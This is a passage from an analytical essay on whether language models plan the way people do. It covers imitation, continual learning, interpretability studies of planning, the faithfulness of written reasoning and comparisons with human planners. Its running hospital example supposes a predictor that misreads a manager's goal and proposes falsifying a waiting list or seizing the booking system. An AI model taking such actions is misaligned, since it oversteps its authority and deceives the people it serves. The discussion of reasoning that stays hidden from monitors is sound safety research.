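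Limited computation also affects how a model predicts the manager's plan, but the effect depends on whether the model can write out its reasoning. A network with a vast amount of computation for each token could search through timetables by its own methods and then predict the manager's conclusion, but one with little computation can't do the equivalent of a week of her thinking in a single token. If it has to give the plan straight away, without writing out its reasoning, it will probably use a shortcut, such as predicting the most common plan for that kind of hospital.

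A model can do more processing in sequence when it writes out its reasoning. A network with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers of processing in sequence before it produces a token. Over 1,000 tokens it can do up to 100,000, because it reads each token it writes before producing the next. Any long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, and the model learned to produce text mostly from human writing.

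The task also has to be fairly close to the training data, because networks that agree on familiar tasks may differ on unfamiliar ones. A plan can still be new as a whole if its parts are familiar. Perhaps nobody has scheduled clinics for a hospital with exactly these wards and staff, but people have done each part of the work many times and written about it.

A plan for evening clinics meets these conditions reasonably well, but a plan for whole-brain emulation meets hardly any of them, since nobody has worked out how to do it and written down the reasoning. Even when all the conditions hold, a model could produce a plan through a process unlike human reasoning and then write human-looking steps for it.

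### Planning well for the wrong goal

A predictor might handle some parts of the manager's thinking much better than others. One natural way to predict her plan is to infer what she wants and then work out how to get it. Some researchers worry about a predictor that is very good at planning but mediocre at inferring goals. It could predict well throughout training and later return an excellent plan for a goal the manager never had.

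In the hospital, managers who want patients treated sooner and managers who only want a smaller number on the report may both open evening clinics in an ordinary year, so records of evening clinics don't help distinguish the two goals. Suppose the predictor assigns 90% probability to the first goal and 10% to the second, samples one of them, and makes the ideal plan for it. The ideal plan for the second goal is D (seize the booking system), so D appears in 10% of the predictor's plans, compared with 0.1% of people's.

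A predictor that followed human steps could misjudge the goal just as often and do less damage. Suppose only managers who care about the number propose C (falsify the list) or D (seize computer systems), and they propose C 98% of the time because people rarely think of D. The predictor would then return D in about 0.2% of draws and C in 9.8%. That is still a bad record, but hospitals know how to look for falsified lists.

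Learned patterns of behaviour might be enough to predict a decision that the manager makes in a minute, so the predictor may not need to be able to plan. If she would think for two weeks, however, the predictor has to choose which of many possible lines of thought to follow, and choosing well is itself a kind of planning. The predictor could become very good at this without planning the way she does.

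Another objection is that training will correct the error. A similar predictor with a better idea of the manager's goal would make better predictions, so training should favour it as soon as some examples distinguish the two. This is right if such examples exist, and an extremely accurate predictor would not have the problem. But the most informative examples would show managers who had an easy way to seize the booking system and declined to use it. Few managers have ever been in that position, and the ones who have been there probably didn't write about it.

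### Learning during a long project

A manager who spends a year working on the waiting list may understand referrals better in the spring than she did in the autumn, and her later plans will draw on that. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability. A language model that discusses a topic in one conversation normally has no record of it in the next.

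Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitation. He imagines a model trained to imitate another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The program improves because practice changes its weights. Developers then freeze the imitator's weights and have it predict one move after another. To copy the program's improvement, and not just its play at some stage, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights.

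Byrnes accepts that an ideal Solomonoff inductor could do this, because its hypotheses include the learning program. A trained network is limited to what a fixed network can compute, and he thinks letting it write out its reasoning makes no difference. He thinks that the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to carry them out, and that a system that does so is no longer doing imitation learning.

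Byrnes's human example is Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks language models are good at imitating Joe both as he is today and as he is a month later. But he thinks they can't imitate the learning process in between, at least not in a way that would extend to a person who spends years building a field absent from the training data. He allows that a model can reproduce very short stretches of learning from what is in its prompt.

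In a separate exchange, Byrnes proposed a test that uses chess ratings. Developers would train AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to a grandmaster's rating of 2,500. They would train an imitator on every stage of that progress, freeze it, and have it continue improving to 3,500. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 1,000-point lead is expected to score 99.7% of the available points. Byrnes was sure that the imitator would fail. His opponent agreed at first, but later said that a future imitator could succeed if it also had a way to play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

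Some commenters thought Byrnes was blaming imitation for a limit of today's networks. One pointed out that a network's number of layers limits how many learning steps it can carry out in a single pass, however it was trained. Writing gives the model more steps, as it does for planning, but its notes then have to substitute for the weight changes that other systems use to learn. Byrnes doubts that they can, arguing that no collection of notes would let a 15-year-old replace a 35-year-old expert without spending the 20 years in between. A commenter found this too strict, since a system might fill a database with the useful knowledge of a thousand textbooks that nobody had yet written, and most people would call that learning.

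The experiments so far don't settle the matter. One commenter cited a network that had imitated another program's learning history and then seemed to learn new control tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes replied that the network had probably seen the other program's later and better play, so it could have copied the finished strategy. Similarly, a person who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game can often do it in two. The commenter conceded that this probably explained the main comparison, but still thought, with less confidence, that the results on new tasks showed real learning. Byrnes suggested a cleaner experiment that would cut off the learning history well before the other program reaches its best and test whether the network keeps improving.

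Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, gave people and language models the same new material to learn. People generalised well from it, and the best learners did so by actively forming efficient representations. Models fine-tuned on the material largely failed to generalise and relied more on their prior expectations. This suggests that letting a model's weights change would not be enough to make it learn as people do, though the study used only one simple task. The study does not test Byrnes's claim about frozen models, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

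Byrnes's opponent hoped for a system that would learn how people learn purely by imitating them. Byrnes expects developers to add some other source of learning instead. The system's plans would then come to depend on whatever drives that learning, and Cohen and Hutter's argument, which covers only pure imitators, would no longer apply.

This matters little for a plan someone could write in an afternoon, but it matters a great deal for the use Hubinger and colleagues have in mind, where a model predicts what a researcher would report after a year of work. If Byrnes is right, a frozen model could write a convincing report, but the report would lack whatever the researcher could discover only by doing that year of work.

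### Comparisons with the brain

Cannell and Pope were both optimistic partly because they thought networks and brains arrive at similar solutions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* supports part of this idea by describing predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to reduce the error, much as training adjusts a network's weights. The essay also warns against confusing a training goal with the thinking that results from it. For example, evolution selected people for reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction.

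This is a good answer to the claim that a next-token predictor can't really reason. It gives less support to the idea that such a predictor reasons like a person, because if the goal does not determine the thinking, two systems with similar goals may think quite differently.

One of the essay's examples is an Anthropic study of how a Claude model predicts the end of a line of text. The model represents its position in the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and it compares positions by rotating the helices. The closest parallel the essay offers in the brain is a group of cells that track location with doughnut-shaped patterns of activity. Neither resembles anything a person would report thinking, but the two are only loosely alike, and tracking a position is very different from planning.

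Neuroscientists have also compared brains and language models directly, by recording people's brain activity with electrodes and checking whether it correlates with the activity inside a model that processes the same words. Some have found such correlations, which suggests that models and the brain's language areas encode some of the same information. Part of a correlation could come from something as simple as word length or frequency, so researchers have to rule that out before they infer a deeper similarity. One participant in the debate over Yudkowsky's post thought the question would need decades more study and better electrodes.

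Even a very close match with the brain's language areas would be little evidence of how a network plans. In people, those areas are largely separate from the ones that handle other kinds of problem, and some patients who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still solve puzzles and organise their day. A network could encode the words of the hospital's plan much as a manager's language areas do and still choose the plan in a way she never would.

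## What experiments inside models show about planning

Researchers also study the network while it runs, because they cannot tell from a plan's text how the model produced it. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. Researchers with a copy of the network can read these activations, or change them and see what the network does next.

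### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that learns to predict a fact from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that somebody audits a hospital's waiting list. She runs the model on thousands of hospital reports, half of which describe an audited list, and trains the probe to identify that half using only the activations. If the probe does well on new reports, the activations contain the information.

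A probe's success at reading a fact from a model's activations is little evidence of how the model chooses a plan. For example, a probe might find that a model knows whether there will be an audit, but an honest manager would know this too and would redesign the schedule either way. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but writing even numbers takes no planning. A flexible probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself, so careful researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

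An intervention changes the activations partway through the computation. For example, a researcher could replace the activations for an audited list with those for an unaudited one without changing the prompt. If the model then proposed plan C (falsify the list) much more often, its choice would depend on whether the hospital was likely to catch the fraud. A probe could not show this, because it can also detect information that never affects the output.

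This intervention would show that the audit matters, but not whether the model compared the four plans or just followed a rule such as "no audit, so delete names". A crude edit can also change the output just by disrupting the network, so researchers check that random edits have less effect.

### The board in Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both methods involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, so the training data did not include the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

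Memorizing games could not explain this. The researchers removed every game that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and retrained the network. It still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network misclassified about a quarter. Simpler probes, which can only add up weighted activations, never got below 20% error. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that simple probes do work if they are trained to label squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When a probe fails, the model may therefore still contain the information in a different form.

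Li and colleagues intervened by altering the activations until the probe read one square differently, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had no effect on them. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, which could not have appeared in the network's training data. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later reported that seven language models all learned the layout of the board.

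Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. But this isn't planning, since the network only had to continue random games with legal moves, and it could do that without working out what would happen two moves later. The researchers trained another version on championship games. Its choices depended on many squares besides those that made a move legal, which suggests that it had learned some strategy. The researchers did not test whether it looked ahead.

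### Good directions from a bad map

Othello-GPT encouraged the view that a network which predicts well must have learned how its world works. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this view with taxi rides in Manhattan. Its networks took an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random delays were added to the streets, and a third on random routes.

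All three networks looked excellent by the usual measures. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and probes identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first network found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips.

However, legal next moves are weak evidence, as the paper shows with a simplified version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random and stores nothing about the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

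A stricter test compares two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination. The same streets are open to both, so a model with an accurate map should accept the same continuations for both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained with delays scored 0.05, and the one trained on wandering routes scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the last network's directions, some streets ran in impossible directions and others would have needed flyovers.

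The networks also handled detours poorly. When the researchers forced the shortest-route network to take the legal turn it rated least likely at 1% of turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10% of turns, the share fell to 6%. The wandering network was much more robust, and 51% of its routes were still valid when 75% of turns were detours.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the wandering network and reached a different conclusion about it. They could identify 99.6% of Manhattan's intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to move the taxi to another corner one turn from its destination. The network then produced the correct turn from the new corner in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without an edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random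 intersections.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but sometimes misrepresents its current position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the pattern for a wrong corner can become stronger than the pattern for the right one. Training included almost no such rides. Strengthening the correct pattern after every move raised the success rate on detours from 63% to 72% and the score on the two-taxi test from 0.52 to 0.69, though many failures remain unexplained. The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same measures. In the one that found 97% of shortest routes, the researchers could reliably identify only 13% of intersections.

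The wandering network is also the clearest example so far of a world model that researchers can separate from the generating process. Besides the map, it has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern that represents the direction of the destination. Without the compass, the network still makes legal turns but rarely reaches distant destinations. The researchers could also adjust another pattern to make the taxi meander like the rides in its training data or head almost straight for its goal. Knowing only that the network has an excellent map of Manhattan is therefore not enough to predict which kind of route it will take.

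A driver who uses a compass to always take the street that points most nearly at the destination is pursuing a goal but hasn't planned a route. The experiments show a representation that guides action and, at most, a very simple kind of planning, but not that the network compares whole routes before its first move.

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the square of the distance between them. The network's answers implied a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of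 the cosine of a mass. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The paper concludes that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. The test shows how a network extends what it has learned to a new task, but it does not examine the activations directly, and the taxi case shows that a network with good internal representations can still give poor answers. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who wants plans that go beyond the training data. A model might predict hospital reports very well and still be poor at predicting what would happen under a funding rule that no hospital has tried.

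### Preparing for later words

A language model writes one token at a time, but it could still plan without writing the plan down. The network has access to its earlier activations as well as the earlier text, and it could use those activations to prepare for later tokens.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compared two explanations for why probes can often predict later tokens. The network might compute some information specifically to help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one, which the paper calls pre-caching. Or the information that helps predict the next token might also happen to help with later ones, which the paper calls breadcrumbs.

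The researchers changed the training to tell these explanations apart. Normally, when a network mispredicts the fiftieth token, training also adjusts its computation at the tenth, because the later prediction draws on it. They blocked these adjustments, so training improved the computation at each position only for predicting the next token. If breadcrumbs are enough, the restricted network should do about as well as a normal one.

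On an artificial task that was very hard without preparation, a normal network did well and the restricted one did as badly as a program that always answers zero. On ordinary English, the difference was slight for the small model GPT-2. The average penalty was 3.28 for the normal network and 3.40 for the restricted one, so the normal network typically gave the correct next token about 13% more probability. A network that could not use earlier activations at all had a penalty of 5.33. Breadcrumbs therefore accounted for most of what GPT-2 gained from the earlier text. The benefit of preparation grew with model size, and Wu and colleagues considered it no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion weights.

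Pre-caching is weaker than planning, since a network can store a sum for later use without having a goal. It is also compatible with the myopic predictor that Hubinger and colleagues assume, since the network prepares its activations for later text without trying to change it.

### Choosing a word before its article

Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter standard, counting a network as planning only if it represents a later word or idea and this representation causes it to write both that word and earlier words that fit. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a network may represent *Austin* early on, but it would have written *is* anyway, so the sentence is no evidence that it worked backwards from its goal.

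Their main test was the choice between *a* and *an*. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write *an* if it is about to write *accountant*. They tested Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote *a*. The largest wrote *an* in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Some mid-sized models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

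The researchers then used a method that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, each of which should respond to one concept. The models had features for *accountant* that were active before they wrote the article. When the researchers switched these features off, the models became less likely to write *an*. When they made the features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed, the model became much more likely to get the article right. Changing random features did not improve performance. These changes made little difference for words that take *a*, presumably because the models write *a* by default.

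Hanna and Ameisen point out that the models also matched *is* or *are* to a number they had yet to write. They argue that this is much harder to explain away than the choice of *an*, which could arise if the network treated "an accountant" as a single long word. This seems to be real planning, but it reaches only one or two words ahead. People probably also settle on *accountant* before they say *an*, though the experiment compares the models with a definition of planning, not with human speakers.

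### Rhymes

Writing rhyming verse requires looking further ahead. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Hanna and Ameisen describe the study, a feature for *rabbit* controlled the rhyme and also shaped the words leading up to it. When the researchers changed the feature, the final word and the rest of the line changed too.

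Of these experiments, this one comes closest to human-like planning. A poet may well think of *rabbit* first and then look for a line that ends with it. But the likeness is in the order of the decisions, and the study doesn't show that the model found the word the way a poet would. The model is also closed, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on it.

Evidence of planning is weaker in open models. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 models complete 985 couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyme in advance, but they seldom chose the earlier words to suit it. When the researchers pushed the models towards a particular word in ordinary prose, the models planned to some extent, and the larger ones planned more.

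Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probes and interventions can give very different results. They used rhyming couplets, such as one that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and might end with *night*. In three families of open models, a probe could often predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The signal was stronger in larger models. In ordinary text, by contrast, a probe predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

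The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, almost none did, even though the probe had found the rhyme at the line break. Those models instead referred back to the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. Ma and Rui say that *fright* may leave a trace at the line break just because the network attends to the word there, even if nothing later uses the trace. They add that *What's the plan?* (2026), which nudged models towards chosen rhymes, also found that most open models of up to 30 billion weights rely on the last word.

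The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. The test measured only whether the last word matched the new rhyme. It does not show that Gemma chose the earlier words to lead up to it, which is half of what Hanna and Ameisen count as planning. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

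The second line of a couplet has about eight tokens, while a hospital plan has hundreds. The models in these studies are also far behind the strongest ones in use in 2026. The results show that a language model can hold an aim it has not written down and write towards it, but they are very weak evidence about whether current models do so over a whole plan.

### Search that nobody built in

Games and puzzles are better places to look for longer plans because good play often depends on what happens several moves later. Jenner and colleagues (2024) reported evidence of look-ahead in a chess system's neural network, although nobody had programmed that part of the system to search. The network represented moves it predicted for later in the game, and interfering with those representations worsened its choice of the current move.

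Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in search that had learned by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one permanently stuck. Using probes, they found that the agent represented the routes along which it would later push the boxes. When they edited these representations, the agent's moves changed to match.

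These two results are stronger evidence of planning than any result from rhymes, since they show a sequence of future actions influencing the present one. But they are not evidence of human-like planning, because training would have rewarded both systems for any method of looking ahead that won games or solved puzzles, whether or not a person could follow it. The worry for the hospital is that developers can end up with a system that searches for successful plans without having written that search themselves.

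How far ahead a network represents its output seems to depend on its task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared networks trained on artificial grammars, where nearby tokens largely determine each other, with networks trained to find paths. Before the first token of the answer, the grammar networks' activations contained information mainly about the next few tokens, while the path-finding networks' activations also contained a good deal about later ones. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Still, the finding fits the chess and Sokoban results, and it suggests that models trained on long tasks are more likely to develop long plans than models trained to predict the next word.

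### Predicting and acting

An assistant that outlines its answer before writing might be worse at predicting other people's text. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with human feedback are worse than their base models at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents, although they are better at writing long, coherent answers. They suggest that these models restrict randomness by following implicit blueprints, and that there may be a basic trade-off between predicting text and acting.

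Suppose a base model is continuing a board's minutes. It has to allow for anything the board might do next, so it keeps both plan A (hire staff) and plan B (redesign scheduling) open until the text rules one out. An assistant writing a ten-page proposal that has to be coherent does better to commit to B early and leave out whatever doesn't fit. That commitment would make it bad at predicting how someone else's proposal will continue.

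Newer models seem to show at least part of this trade-off. Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting people, but they tested laboratory responses rather than arbitrary documents and did not measure whether the models that predicted worst also wrote the best long texts. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-trained models give less varied answers, which also fits the idea of blueprints.

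The blueprint is a conjecture. A narrow range of outputs could come from an outline that the model settles on at the start. It could also come from post-training on examples with the same structure, which would make each next paragraph predictable without any outline. To distinguish the two, researchers would need an intervention like the one on rhymes. They would change the supposed outline early on and check whether the later sections changed to match. Until then, the trade-off is evidence that the plan distribution changed, but only a hint of planning.

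### Whether the written steps cause the answer

The steps a reasoning model writes before its plan may record how it generated the plan, or the model may have selected the plan before writing them.

Researchers can intervene on text as well as on activations. In the evening clinic example, the model works out that the hospital needs 200 clinics, or four a week for 50 weeks. A researcher could change 200 to 300 and let the model continue. If it recommends six clinics a week, the plan depends on the written step. If it still recommends four, the number probably came from somewhere else, although the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a careful manager would. To find out which happened, the researcher could delete the step, or check the activations to see whether the model represented "four a week" before it wrote any working.

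Replacing the steps with filler, such as a row of dots, can also reveal useful computation that the text does not show. Wu and colleagues found evidence of this in a multiplication task, where pre-caching seemed to let the network use the filler. They suggest that networks trained only to predict the immediate next token might be unable to use filler this way, which would make them easier to monitor.

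Filler tokens give a network more room to compute in parallel, but they can't pass an intermediate result from one token to the next, because the text is the same whatever the network has computed. Filler therefore doesn't help with a chain of steps too long for the network's layers, so the written steps of a long plan are more likely to matter than those of a short one.

Even when the written steps affect the plan, a reader may misunderstand them. If a researcher changed 200 to 300 and the model then planned six clinics a week, that would show that the model uses the number, but not why it chose clinics over deleting names. The model could have made that choice in its activations before writing the first step, and the researcher would have to intervene there to find out.

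## How closely model plans match human plans

Most people who use a model's plans can't look inside the model, but they can compare its plans with human plans for the same task. For example, a hospital could give its waiting-list problem to fifty managers and to a model. The findings would depend heavily on which features of the plans it compared.

### What there is to compare

The simplest comparison checks whether the model picks the plan that a person picked. This can mislead, because people disagree. In the hospital example, 70% of managers propose plan A (hire staff), 25% propose plan B (redesign scheduling) and nearly all the rest propose plan C (falsify the list). A model that always proposes plan A matches a randomly chosen manager 70% of the time. A model that proposes each plan exactly as often as the managers do matches only 55% of the time, although it reproduces the group's choices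 much better.

The hospital has to compare the spread of plans to notice this. One measure is the share of probability that would have to move between plans to turn the model's distribution into the managers'. The table applies both measures to a model that has learned the managers' probabilities perfectly, with temperature applied to the probabilities of the four whole plans.

| Temperature | Chance of matching a random manager | Probability that would have to move |
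|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 18% |
| 1 | 55% | 0% |
| 2 | 45% | 17% |

Lowering the temperature makes this model look more human on one measure and less human on the other. Many researchers avoid this problem by recording the probability the model gave to what each person actually did. They usually report it as the penalty that developers use in training, where lower is better. A model that always returned A would get an infinite penalty the first time a manager proposed B.

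Comparing how often models and people produce rare plans takes very large samples with any of these measures. If a model writes 300 plans and none is plan D (seize the booking system), its true rate of D could still be 1%, ten times the managers' rate, because a model with that rate would produce no D in 300 plans about 5% of the time.

Researchers also compare how far ahead a planner looks, what mistakes it makes and how long it takes. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* measures look-ahead with puzzles in which people trace a path through a grid to collect gems, without visiting any point twice. Always moving to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to plan for up to eight gems at once. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to people and language agents. Each of its three games has a tempting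 short-sighted strategy, such as flipping as many discs as possible in a version of Othello, and researchers can tell from the moves whether a player still relies on it.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) combines accuracy, errors and time in one score:

PM = αA + βE + γT, where α + β + γ = 1

A equals 1 / (1 + |Δ|), where Δ is how much more accurate the model is than people, on average. E is the share of tests on which the model makes human-like errors. T is the average of 1 / (1 + d), where d is the difference between the model's time and the human time, divided by the human time.

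A single score can hide large differences between a model and people. If a model beats people by 20 points on one test and trails them by 20 on another, the differences cancel and A is a perfect 1. A model that answers instantly gets 0.5 for time, the same as one that takes twice as long as a person. With equal weights, an instant model could therefore score 0.5 overall without matching human accuracy on either test or making any human-like errors.

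### The human baseline

Some of the most detailed measurements of human planning come from van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to think through.

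The researchers could not observe what players were thinking, so they wrote a program that plans as they suspected people do and fitted it to each player's moves. The program scores a position by counting features such as three in a row. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and dropping moves that look poor. To mimic human weaknesses, it adds random noise to the scores and sometimes overlooks a feature, as a distracted player might.

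Forty people played against each other in pairs. The program predicted 40.8% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it, on a board with up to 36 free squares. People facing the same position do not all make the same move, so no program could predict every one, and 40.8% is a better result than it sounds. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses neural networks to estimate the highest accuracy any program could reach in predicting moves in this game, known as the noise ceiling.

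The program also predicted people better than perfect play did. Thirty observers who watched short clips of games could tell human players from the program only 55.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The program's search also helped to predict how long players took over a move and where on the board they looked, with average correlations of 0.35 and 0.54. This is unusually good evidence that the program and people plan in similar ways, since neither the times nor the eye movements were used to fit the program.

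Van Opheusden and colleagues used the fitted program to estimate that people plan about four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Among 30 people who played over five sessions, the estimate rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and lapses of attention became rarer. The players gained about 90 rating points, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. A thousand users of a mobile app also planned further ahead and overlooked less as they gained experience.

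Looking further ahead does not always help, even for people. In another experiment, 30 players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned deeper when they had more time but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more features.

The estimate of four to six moves is probably too high. Earlier studies found lower numbers, and the program often keeps searching after its choice is settled. The estimate fell when the researchers added a rule that stops the search sooner. Beginners also plan differently from experienced players. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, beginners quickly consider a few possibilities without looking far ahead. Whether a model looks as far ahead as humans do therefore depends partly on how experienced the humans are.

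### Language models on the same board

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play this game against each other in 1,404 games. Reasoning models write out the moves they consider, so the researchers could use GPT-5 to extract search trees from the text. They checked its work against trees that people had extracted. Full reasoning was available for only 14 models, so this part of the study leaves out proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

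The models' deepest line of play averaged 1.0 to 3.5 moves, depending on the model, well short of the human estimate. The two figures are hard to compare because the human estimate is inferred from people's moves and may be too high, while the models' figure leaves out any look-ahead a network does in its activations without writing it down.

A fairer comparison is whether looking ahead affects the choice of move. Chen and colleagues tried to predict each model's moves from its own search tree. One method scored a candidate move by the position immediately after it. Another looked ahead to the positions at the ends of the tree and assumed that each side would play its best move. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that the look-ahead method predicts people's moves better, but the method without look-ahead was better for every language model. On turns where only one of the two methods was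 right, it was the one without look-ahead 1,236 times and the one with look-ahead 512 times.

The researchers then deleted parts of the written reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting the final statement of the decision hardly ever changed the move. Deleting everything about the chosen move as well changed it in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the figure fell below 5%, and putting back the deeper look-ahead made almost no further difference. So the written steps did influence the move, but the deep ones hardly mattered. (A paragraph about immediate consequences could contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead, in which case the deeper steps matter more than they seem to.)

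Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference after controlling for the number of candidates. Chen and colleagues compare the models to human novices, whose choices also rest on shallow evaluation, although the models write like experts. If a model planning for a hospital wrote a page about what the nurses' union will do in the autumn, that page would be poor evidence that the forecast influenced the plan. However, the study covers only one game, and the tournament's proprietary models are more than a year old.

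### Fitting a model to human choices

These models had learned from human text in general. A developer who wants closer likeness can train a model directly on records of what people chose. The largest attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with the language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on data from 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices. They left Llama's weights unchanged and added new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. Training took about five days on a single processor.

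The researchers held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average penalty on their choices was 0.44, which is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 64%. The average penalty was 0.58 for Llama (56%) and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks (57%). Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one of the experiments.

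It also did well on some experiments missing from its training data. Its training included games with two slot machines but none with three, yet it predicted people's choices among three much better than Llama or a specialised model did. It also outperformed both models when a familiar game about spaceships was rewritten as a story about magic carpets.

The spaceship game is the closest of these tasks to planning. A player chooses a spaceship, lands on a planet and asks an alien for treasure. Some players repeat choices that earned treasure, others use what they know about where the spaceships go, and many mix the two. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself many times, its runs showed the same range of approaches, so it had learned something about how people differ, which a model of the average player would not capture.

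### Predicting one choice and making all of them

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting a person's next choice is very different from behaving like a person. In one of its tasks, a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds.

A program can predict nearly all of a person's choices and still play very differently. Suppose a player notices the change and switches machines once, after five more rounds. A program that always predicts "same as last time" gets 98 of the player's 99 later choices right. If the program plays by itself, however, it never switches, so it can expect about 50 payouts, while the player can expect about 77.

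Centaur has a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the task better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. A simple learning program made the choices that Centaur predicted, so this part of the study compares Centaur with a standard theory of human learning and not directly with people.

Namazova and colleagues used human data for a game in which players know whether they have one free choice left or six. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it played the game itself, it did not show this increase in exploration. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in this game and explored to a similar degree. Centaur could earn a similar amount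 through a different pattern of choices, but the two findings about exploration are harder to reconcile.

In a third task, players sort cards by a rule they must infer, which changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this task and was less accurate than people. The test measures two kinds of error, sticking to an old rule and losing track of the right one, and Centaur made many more of both.

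If a hospital asks a model each week what the hospital's manager would do next, and then does it, the hospital will soon have a record of the model's choices instead of the manager's. A high score for predicting real managers from their own past decisions would not show how well the model plans from such a record.

### Other criticisms of Centaur

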